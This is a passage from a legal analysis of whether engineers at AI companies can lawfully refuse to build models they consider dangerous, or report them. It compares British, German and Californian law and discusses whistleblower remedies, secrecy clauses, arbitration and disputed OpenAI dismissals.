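No British tribunal appears to have decided whether a belief about catastrophic AI risk meets these criteria. The engineer in Case A should easily meet most of them. The survival of humanity is a weighty aspect of human life, and her view is coherent enough that senior people at AI companies have published higher estimates of the risk than hers. The fifth criterion excludes very little, since the Employment Appeal Tribunal said in *Forstater v CGD Europe* (2021) that only beliefs akin to Nazism or totalitarianism would fail it.

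The second criterion, that a belief must be more than an opinion based on present information, is hard to meet because "AI may kill us all" sounds very much like such an opinion. The criterion comes from the case of Andrew McClintock, a magistrate who did not want to place children with same-sex couples. He said there was too little research on how the children would fare. The tribunal treated this as a view about the evidence, which he might change if the evidence improved. A 2% estimate of the risk from AI is an even clearer example, since a careful engineer would probably revise it after every new model.

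Yet Nicholson's belief also depended on science. He would presumably have started flying again if climatologists had discovered that carbon dioxide was harmless. Burton rejected the argument that this dependence disqualified the belief. The important part was the moral duty Nicholson drew from the science and the way it governed his life.

An employee who had stayed away from work in July 2020 argued before a tribunal that her fear of catching Covid and passing it to her vulnerable partner was a philosophical belief. The tribunal accepted that she was afraid but held that fear of physical harm, together with views on how to avoid it, is a reaction to a threat and not a protected belief.

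The engineer therefore needs to present herself as more like Nicholson than like the frightened employee. "There is a 2% chance that this model will kill us" is a forecast, while "It is wrong to take part in building something that might end humanity, and I try to live accordingly" is a moral belief that relies on a forecast. Someone can easily make the forecast without holding the moral belief, as Devin Kim's supervisor at xAI did if Kim's complaint is accurate.

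A tribunal would want evidence that she lives by the duty, and her employer would point out that she took a job at an AI company. That weakens her case but doesn't defeat it, because many people join AI companies believing that careful people should work there, and a belief can grow stronger as the models become more capable. Her case would be better if she had turned down earlier projects, given money to safety research or raised the issue repeatedly before her refusal. She has a reasonable chance of meeting the second criterion, but a tribunal could decide either way.

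### Holding a belief and refusing the work

Legal protection for a belief does not by itself give an employee the right to refuse work because of it. A British company that dismisses an engineer because it dislikes her beliefs about AI commits direct discrimination, which no business reason can excuse. But if it dismisses her for refusing to do her job, a tribunal will probably treat the refusal, rather than the belief behind it, as the reason for the dismissal.

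Lillian Ladele, a registrar in the London borough of Islington, refused to conduct civil partnerships for same-sex couples because of her Christian faith, and the council disciplined her. In 2009 the Court of Appeal rejected her claim, holding that the council had disciplined her for refusing part of her work, not for her religion. It also held that the council could require all its registrars to conduct civil partnerships as part of its commitment to equal treatment. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights found, by five votes to two, no violation of her rights.

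An employee in this position can still claim indirect discrimination. She must show that a rule applying to everyone, such as "engineers train the models we assign them", puts people who share her belief at a particular disadvantage. The company then has to show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

The engineer's case is stronger than Ladele's in one respect, because the council was protecting gay couples from discrimination, an aim that judges gave great weight, while an AI company would be protecting its schedule. If the company had plenty of other work for someone with her skills, a tribunal might well find it disproportionate to dismiss her instead of moving her. If she would accept only work that did not make any model stronger, and the company had none, she would probably lose.

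British law gives employees more protection when they speak about their beliefs than when they refuse work because of them. In *Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025), the Court of Appeal ruled for a school employee dismissed over Facebook posts criticising what schools teach about sex and gender. An employer that dismisses someone for expressing a protected belief must show that the dismissal was a proportionate response to something objectionable in how they expressed it. So if a tribunal accepted the engineer's belief as protected, she would be safer saying publicly that building such models is wrong, without revealing secrets, than refusing to build one.

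### The German doctors and nuclear war

The closest precedent for Case A comes from Germany. In the 1980s, a pharmaceutical company there was developing a drug to suppress nausea and vomiting, chiefly in cancer patients receiving radiation or chemotherapy. According to an internal paper, the market would be significantly larger if the drug worked against radiation sickness, whether from cancer treatment or nuclear war. Doctors in the research department concluded that armies might give it to soldiers so they could keep fighting after a nuclear attack. They feared this would make nuclear war easier to contemplate. They refused to work on the drug, and the company dismissed them.

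The risk the doctors objected to was diffuse in almost every respect. They could not say which war they had in mind, who would die in it, or when. The harm depended on the decisions of governments and armies, and the drug's ordinary use was to relieve suffering. Even if the war had come, the doctors' own contribution would have been tiny. An American court would very likely have called their objection speculative.

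On May 24, 1989, Germany's Federal Labour Court (*Bundesarbeitsgericht*) set aside a lower court's ruling for the company (2 AZR 285/88). German employers may direct their employees' work, but they must do so fairly, which includes taking account of the constitutional freedom of conscience. They may not assign work that puts an employee in a conflict of conscience if they could reasonably avoid that conflict.

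The court defined a decision of conscience subjectively, as a serious moral decision, concerned with good and evil, that a person experiences as so binding that she could not act against it without grave distress. The employee must explain the conflict in enough detail for a judge to see that it is real and serious. But the judge does not decide whether her conscience is right, so the doctors did not have to prove that a nuclear war was likely or that the drug would make one more likely.

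This did not give them a right to keep their jobs whatever the cost to the company. The court required a weighing of both sides' interests, with particular attention to three matters:

- whether the employee should have expected the conflict when she signed her contract
- whether the company urgently needed this particular employee to do the work
- whether it had to expect many more conflicts of the same kind

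If the company had no other suitable work, it could still dismiss the employee with notice, but for her inability to do the job rather than for misconduct. The Federal Labour Court sent the case back to the lower court to settle the remaining facts.

The same court confirmed both halves of the rule in 2011, in the case of a Muslim supermarket worker who had refused to stack shelves with alcohol. It held that his refusal could justify dismissal, but only if the supermarket had no reasonable way to employ him elsewhere. He also had to say precisely which tasks his religion forbade, so that the supermarket could look for other work for him.

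Suppose the engineer in Case A works in Munich. Her 2% estimate would not defeat her claim, because the court would ask how seriously she takes the moral conflict, not how she calculated the number. She would still have to describe a conflict of conscience, which requires more than saying "I think this is a mistake." A statement such as "I could not live with having helped" might be enough.

She would have difficulty at the weighing of interests. The doctors had joined a company that made medicines and had no particular reason to expect work with a military use, but someone who joins a leading AI company to train models can expect to be told to train a stronger one. Her case would be better if she had joined to work on medical software, or if the company had abandoned a promise to stop at a certain level of risk. The prospect of repeated conflicts also counts against her, since the company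 will want to train another model next year. Her best hope is a transfer to other work. A large AI company also needs people to test models and secure its computers, and if she could do one of those jobs in good conscience, the company should offer her a vacancy before dismissing her.

| | United States (California) | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does her objection in Case A qualify? | Probably not, because it depends on her own reading of the evidence | Possibly, if she can show a moral duty that governs her life | Probably, if she can show a serious conflict of conscience |
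| When can the company still insist on the work? | When excusing her would bring substantial increased costs | When insisting is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim | When it cannot reasonably avoid the conflict |
| Likely result if it has other work for her | She loses | Uncertain | She has a good chance of keeping a job |
| Likely result if it has none | She loses | She loses | The company can dismiss her with notice |

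A drawback of the German approach is that it protects a sincere employee with foolish fears as readily as one with good reasons, and the company has to reorganise its work for both. The drug in the 1989 case appears to have been granisetron, which doctors now routinely use to prevent nausea during chemotherapy. If every researcher had shared the objection, cancer patients might have waited longer for the drug. But, as in Pierce's case, the company could continue the research with other staff.

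### Conscience clauses for particular acts

Legislators have sometimes avoided these arguments by specifying what an employee may refuse to do. Under Britain's Abortion Act 1967, nobody has a duty to participate in an abortion if they conscientiously object, unless it is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury to her. Objectors have to prove that their objection is one of conscience, but a tribunal doesn't weigh it against the hospital's staffing needs.

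In the United States, the Church Amendments of the 1970s protect many health workers who refuse to perform or assist in abortions or sterilisations. Another federal law lets prison staff with moral or religious objections refuse to take part in executions.

Some clauses extend to research. Under Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, a scientist with a conscientious objection can refuse any activity the Act governs, including research on human embryos. A broader clause, in one of the Church Amendments, protects anyone who refuses, because of religious beliefs or moral convictions, to help with any part of a health programme or research activity funded under a programme of the US Department of Health and Human Services. This protection is not limited to particular procedures and does not depend on whether the research is likely to hurt anyone. An engineer building a model with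 such funding might be able to use it, but the engineer in Case A could not, because the company funds the work itself.

Even a clear clause can leave open how directly an employee must be involved in an act to have the right to refuse. In *Greater Glasgow Health Board v Doogan* (2014), two Catholic midwives who coordinated a labour ward did not want to supervise colleagues involved in abortions. The UK Supreme Court held that "participate" means taking part in a hands-on capacity, so the midwives had no right to refuse to supervise staff or arrange their rotas. The American law on executions, by contrast, expressly covers people who supervise others.

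Hundreds of people contribute to training a large AI model. Under a clause modelled on the Abortion Act, the engineer who runs the training would probably be covered, while the colleague who buys the chips and the manager who assigns the staff would not. It is less clear whether the people who prepare the training data would be covered. A court would decide which work the clause covers, whereas Thomas could decide for himself which work he objected to.

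A legislature could fairly easily write clauses for some AI work, such as adapting models to select military targets, because a company can identify those tasks in advance and find other people to do them. A clause for Case A would have to name something like "training a model more capable than any now in existence". Abortions are a small part of what most hospitals do, and a hospital can usually run a maternity ward with some staff who will not perform them. Training more capable models is the main business of a leading AI company, so if a legislature gave every engineer an absolute right to refuse that work, the company would have to keep paying people who object to its main business.

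## Proof, remedies and secrecy agreements

An engineer who has done something the law protects can still lose her case. She has to prove that the company punished her for the protected act, and she has to file her claim in time. If she wins, the award may be small compared with the salary and shares she gave up. She has probably also signed a contract that limits what she may reveal and requires her to take disputes to a private arbitrator.

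### Deadlines and burdens of proof

| Route | Deadline | What she must prove about the cause | Who decides | What she can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal workplace safety law, section 11(c) | 30 days | The company would not have punished her otherwise | A federal court, if the Labor Department sues | Her job, lost pay, compensatory and punitive damages |
| Joint protest, National Labor Relations Act | Six months | The protest was a motivating factor; the company can show it would have acted anyway | The NLRB, if its general counsel prosecutes | Her job and lost pay |
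| California, section 1102.5 and SB 53 | Generally three years to sue, one year to complain to the Labor Commissioner | Her act was a contributing factor; the company must then prove it would have acted anyway | A court or the Commissioner | Lost pay, damages, legal fees |
| California public-policy claim | Two years | The protected act was a substantial motivating reason | A court | Lost pay, damages for distress, sometimes punitive damages |
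| New York, section 740 | Two years | The company punished her because of the report or refusal | A court | Her job, lost pay, legal fees, sometimes punitive damages |
| Religion, Title VII | 300 days in California | Her religion was a motivating factor | The EEOC first, then a court | Her job, lost pay, up to $300,000 in other damages |
| Britain, whistleblowing or section 100 | Three months, which the Employment Rights Act 2025 extends to six | The protected act was the main reason | An employment tribunal | Compensation without a cap |

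On the first two routes, she does not control her own case. According to OSHA's guide for investigators, the Secretary of Labor files the lawsuit if the agency finds merit in a complaint. The Act does not let the employee sue on her own if the agency declines. The NLRB's general counsel has similar power over claims about joint protest. The President appoints both officials, so an engineer's claim could depend on how willing an administration is to sue AI companies.

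British employees have to act quickly too. A dismissed whistleblower can ask a tribunal to continue her contract and pay until the hearing, but she must ask within seven days of the dismissal. Employees who rely on section 100(1)(e), which covers protecting other people from danger, cannot get this remedy. The general deadline for bringing a claim is longer but depends on when the reform takes effect, so an employee should file within three months unless a lawyer confirms that she has six.

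### California's burden shift

Under section 1102.6 of California's Labor Code, the employee must first show that her protected act was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. That standard requires the company to show that this is highly probable.

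Many judges nevertheless used a test from federal discrimination law, which requires the employee to show that the company's stated reason was a pretext. The Supreme Court of California ended this in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson managed the sale of PPG's paint in Lowe's stores. He said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not take part. PPG later dismissed him, citing poor performance. The trial judge ruled against him because he could not show that this was a pretext. The Supreme Court unanimously held that he didn't have to, because someone who performs badly may still have lost his job partly for complaining.

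The difference can decide a close case. Suppose a judge thinks it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed an engineer even if she had never reported anything. She would lose under section 11(c), but in California she would win if her report contributed to the decision at all, because the company would have to show it was highly probable that it would have dismissed her anyway, and 60% is not enough.

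The burden shift also applies to a refusal that section 1102.5(c) protects. If an engineer's refusal is unprotected, the company can cite it as an independent reason for dismissing her, even if she also made a protected report. It could prove fairly easily that it would have dismissed her for the refusal alone if it had dismissed others who refused without reporting anything, but not if it had found them other work. She would have a stronger claim if she reported the danger and asked for a transfer before refusing.

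Timing can also help her prove retaliation. California's SB 497, in effect since 2024, creates a rebuttable presumption of retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected act. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, recommends the same rule for AI statutes. The presumption may not cover reports of catastrophic risk under SB 53, because SB 53 protects them in a different chapter of the Labor Code from the one SB 497 refers to.

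### Disputed dismissals at OpenAI

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president whose team set the rules for how people may use its products. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* relays a Wall Street Journal report that she had told colleagues she opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and thought the safeguards against child exploitation material were too weak. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false".

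Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. A colleague may really have complained, and managers may have acted on the complaint more readily because they were tired of her objections. In California, that would be enough for the first step if her objections were protected. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed any vice president over the same complaint. How it had treated other executives accused of discrimination would matter more than what it said about her.

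However, her objections may not have been protected. Sexual content for adults is generally legal, so opposing it does not disclose a violation of law. Her concern about child exploitation comes closer to disclosing a violation, but she would have to show that she raised it with someone who had authority over her or could correct the problem. Thubron (2026) reports in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* that the company's advisory council on well-being had also asked it to reconsider the adult mode. This makes her view look reasonable, but an objection to a lawful product is not a protected disclosure even if it is reasonable.

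OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn raises a different problem of proof. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives their accounts. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Mikita Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Jasmine Wang said she was fired for opening an executive's email, to which she still had access from earlier work. OpenAI replied that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside group.

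An employer that puts nothing in writing may later struggle to produce clear and convincing evidence. OpenAI may well have unpublished records. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal feature in the Hindustan Times, reports that security staff examined the researchers' personal phones and found that some had set their messages to an outside researcher to disappear. The company could treat this as a sign of concealment. The deleted messages might also have been the researchers' best evidence that they had revealed no secrets.

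Even if Korbak could prove everything he says, he might not have a claim, because METR is not among the permitted recipients in sections 1102.5 and 1107.1. He would do better to rely on warnings he gave inside the company. The three researchers say they had raised concerns internally about new model designs that could be harder to understand or control. If those warnings described a danger that SB 53 covers and contributed to the dismissals, they could have a case despite the dispute over METR.

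Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty members of Congress wrote to OpenAI in late October, asking it to explain what the three had shared and to promise not to fire whistleblowers. Such a letter puts pressure on a company but does not oblige it to answer.

### The qualifying period in Britain

A British employee can avoid some of these difficulties by also bringing an ordinary unfair dismissal claim. The employer then has to show that it had a fair reason and acted reasonably, and the employee doesn't have to prove that she is a whistleblower. This claim normally requires two years' service, but the Employment Rights Act 2025 reduces that to six months from January 1, 2027. The government had promised protection from the first day of employment, but gave that up to get the bill through Parliament.

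The change matters for AI companies because they have hired many of their staff recently. Currently, an engineer at Google DeepMind with a year's service would have to prove that her warning was the main reason for her dismissal. After the change, the company will have to prove why it dismissed her, and a tribunal will also examine whether it investigated properly and considered other work for her.

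### What a successful claim is worth

California's civil penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. LawAI contrasts this with the $1 million maximum for other violations of SB 53 and doubts that $10,000 will deter a company with annual revenue above $500 million. A company with $500 million in revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. Ganz and Koch note that AI companies' revenue often exceeds $5 billion, and at $5 billion a company takes in $10,000 about every minute.

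Damages are a much greater risk to the company. Ganz and Koch cite median self-reported pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Two years' lost pay would exceed $1 million. But a court has to value shares that may have no public price, and the whistleblower statutes do not expressly mention equity. Ganz and Koch think employees can probably recover lost equity under existing case law, but want legislators to make that explicit.

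Compensation also comes late. *Lawson* reached the state's highest court more than four years after PPG dismissed him, and the court then decided only which test applied. A foreign engineer on a common type of work visa usually has no more than 60 days after dismissal to find a new sponsor or leave. California courts can order temporary relief while a case continues, including under SB 53. For someone on a visa, an early order putting her back on the payroll could be worth more than damages several years later. Ganz and Koch also propose letting whistleblowers stay in the country temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe their claims.

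### What secrecy terms can forbid

AI companies use confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses, which people often confuse. A confidentiality clause forbids an employee to reveal the company's information, even if she does not criticise it, while a non-disparagement clause forbids her to criticise the company, even if she uses only public information. In Case B, confidentiality is the main obstacle because the engineer's evidence consists of internal test results. In Case A, non-disparagement is the greater threat because the employee can explain her 2% estimate without revealing confidential information.

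A company may generally forbid employees to share model weights, designs or unpublished results with journalists, rivals or outside safety groups, but it may also permit such sharing. According to the Hindustan Times article, Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to give METR staff access similar to an employee's, and told its employees to share information with them except in categories such as model architectures. An Anthropic engineer who answers METR's questions within those limits does not breach her secrecy agreement, but an engineer at a company that hasn't given such permission could be fired for giving the same answers.

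A contract cannot stop an employee from reporting suspected illegality to the authorities. Section 1102.5(a) of the California Labor Code forbids employers to adopt rules against such reports, the state's SB 53 bans contracts that prevent the disclosures it protects, and a federal rule forbids anyone to impede reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In Britain, any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure is void. California also requires non-disparagement clauses to leave employees free to discuss unlawful acts in the workplace, even publicly. None of these rules gives employees a general right to publish details of a lawful but dangerous project.

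An employee has more freedom if she argues for a change in the law. Sections 1101 and 1102 of California's Labor Code forbid employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which the state's Supreme Court has interpreted to include campaigning for a cause. An engineer who publicly supports a bill to pause AI development, without using secret information, probably has better legal protection than one who tells a reporter that her company's next model is dangerous.

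The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also gives people immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover unauthorised access, so an engineer could still be liable for opening files she has no permission to read.

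The words "violation of law" in the federal immunity leave out some disclosures that SB 53 protects. Suppose a covered employee in Case B tells California's Attorney General about the release, which breaks no law. SB 53 forbids the company to punish her, but the federal immunity, read literally, does not cover her because she suspects no violation. If the company sued her for revealing trade secrets, she would have a strong argument that the lawsuit was itself retaliation, but she should not have to rely on it. Ganz and Koch propose extending immunity to every protected disclosure.

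### The Kokotajlo dispute

In April 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement promise that was part of OpenAI's standard exit papers. The terms also barred departing employees from mentioning the promise. By refusing, he risked losing vested equity that made up most of his family's wealth.

The practice became public in May, according to The Information. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the clause also bound the company. Kokotajlo kept his equity. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

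No court ruled on the terms. California bars employers from requiring a release of claims in exchange for wages already due, but OpenAI could have argued that its unusual profit-sharing units were not wages. Kokotajlo would have had to risk a fortune to test this in court. Because most employees would sign rather than sue, the clause could keep people silent even if it was invalid.

A second dispute concerned reports to regulators. In July 2024, whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could penalise staff for speaking to federal regulators and required them to waive rewards offered under federal law, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI denied ever trying to bar such disclosures and published its whistleblowing policy a few months later.

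### Forced arbitration

Many American employers require staff to sign agreements to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Federal law generally makes these agreements enforceable, and in 2023 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that would have stopped employers from requiring them. The arbitrator must still apply section 1102.6, and in California the employer pays most of the fees. But the employee loses her right to a jury and almost any chance of an appeal.

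She can usually still complain to an agency, since an agency that did not sign the agreement can investigate and sue. Some claims are exempt, including those under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by employees who report that a public company has misled its shareholders. An engineer at a listed AI company might prefer to bring a Sarbanes-Oxley claim if the company had hidden a serious risk from investors.

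Arbitration is a particular problem for novel claims. Nobody yet knows whether "specific and substantial danger" in SB 53 covers a model that might escape human control. A published ruling would guide later employees, whereas an arbitrator's decision normally stays private and binds nobody else. Ganz and Koch want AI whistleblower laws to ban compulsory arbitration. Federal law would probably override a state ban, so Congress would have to enact one.

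### What the companies promise

A company can promise more than the law requires, as OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, does in several respects. It covers contractors and interns as well as employees. Staff may raise any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, including "emerging risk from new model capabilities". They may also report to outside authorities, including Congress, without telling the company first. The policy sets no threshold of 50 casualties and does not require the danger to be specific, so the engineer in Case A could use it to raise her fears about the next model.

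It gives her no right to stop working on the model. OpenAI forbids retaliation for "refusing to participate in misconduct", but it defines misconduct as a breach of law or company policy, or a health and safety risk in the workplace, and treats AI safety concerns separately. She may raise a risk to the rest of the world as a safety concern, but she may not refuse work over it.

The definition is more helpful in Case B because it includes intentional violations of OpenAI's own policies on safe development. If managers knowingly ordered a release that broke the company's published safety framework, an engineer could refuse and invoke the policy without finding a statute the release would violate. As with SB 53, managers could remove that argument by changing the framework first.

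The policy also lists as misconduct some things a worried employee might do, such as disclosing information to third parties without authorisation or using unapproved communication channels. An employee who consults an outside safety researcher on a private app may believe she is raising a concern, while the company may consider it misconduct. A safety concern also does not lead to a formal investigation. OpenAI's compliance team may just conclude that the right people are making the decision.

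Other companies have published less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records that OpenAI had a public policy in November 2025, while xAI said its policy was private. Anthropic's policy was also private then, but the company published one in December 2025. AIWI (2025), a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, points out that the published policy covers only suspected breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks. An engineer who thinks the framework itself accepts too much risk could not report that concern under the whistleblowing policy.

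Google's public code of conduct forbids retaliation against people who report possible breaches of the code, company policy or the law. It does not give staff a right to decline projects. The DeepMind employees in London are campaigning for that right, which suggests they do not already have it.

No leading AI company appears to have published a policy giving employees the right to decline work on safety grounds. The nearest precedent is from 2018, when Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees uneasy about military contracts that the company would support those who wanted to move to a different project. This statement of goodwill leaves the company free to decide whether another project is available.

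### Whether an employee could enforce a promise

According to AIWI, internal policies usually create enforceable rights only if they do so explicitly and no employment contract disclaims them. California law is slightly more favorable to employees. In *Guz v. Bechtel*, the state's Supreme Court accepted that personnel policies can form part of an implied contract and limit an employer's power to dismiss. But it noted that a signed agreement to at-will employment will normally override an implied promise to the contrary. Most technology companies have their staff sign such an agreement.

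An engineer dismissed for a refusal that OpenAI's policy covers would argue that the two documents do not conflict, because the company may dismiss her for almost any reason but has promised not to do so for this one. The argument is reasonable because the promise is specific and the company wants people to rely on it. If she won, she would recover lost pay but not punitive damages or damages for distress, because California does not allow either for breach of an employment contract.

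A company can also withdraw a policy. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the Supreme Court of California let an employer end a job-security policy that had no fixed end date, after a reasonable time and with reasonable notice. An AI company could therefore publish a generous right to refuse, use it to recruit cautious researchers, and cancel it before training a model that many of them opposed.

An engineer with enough bargaining power should ask for the right to refuse such work in her signed contract, which the company cannot change without her agreement. The clause should say which work she may decline, who decides whether her objection qualifies, and what happens to her pay and equity if there is no other work. If it only promised to "consider" reassigning her, the company could still refuse. Courts rarely force an employer to keep someone on, so a fixed severance payment would probably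 be worth more to her than a promise of continued employment.

A union could negotiate the same terms for people who lack that power. In Britain, a collective agreement is normally not binding between the union and the employer, but its terms can become part of each employee's contract. The DeepMind staff would therefore need the right to decline projects to be worded so that individual employees could enforce it.
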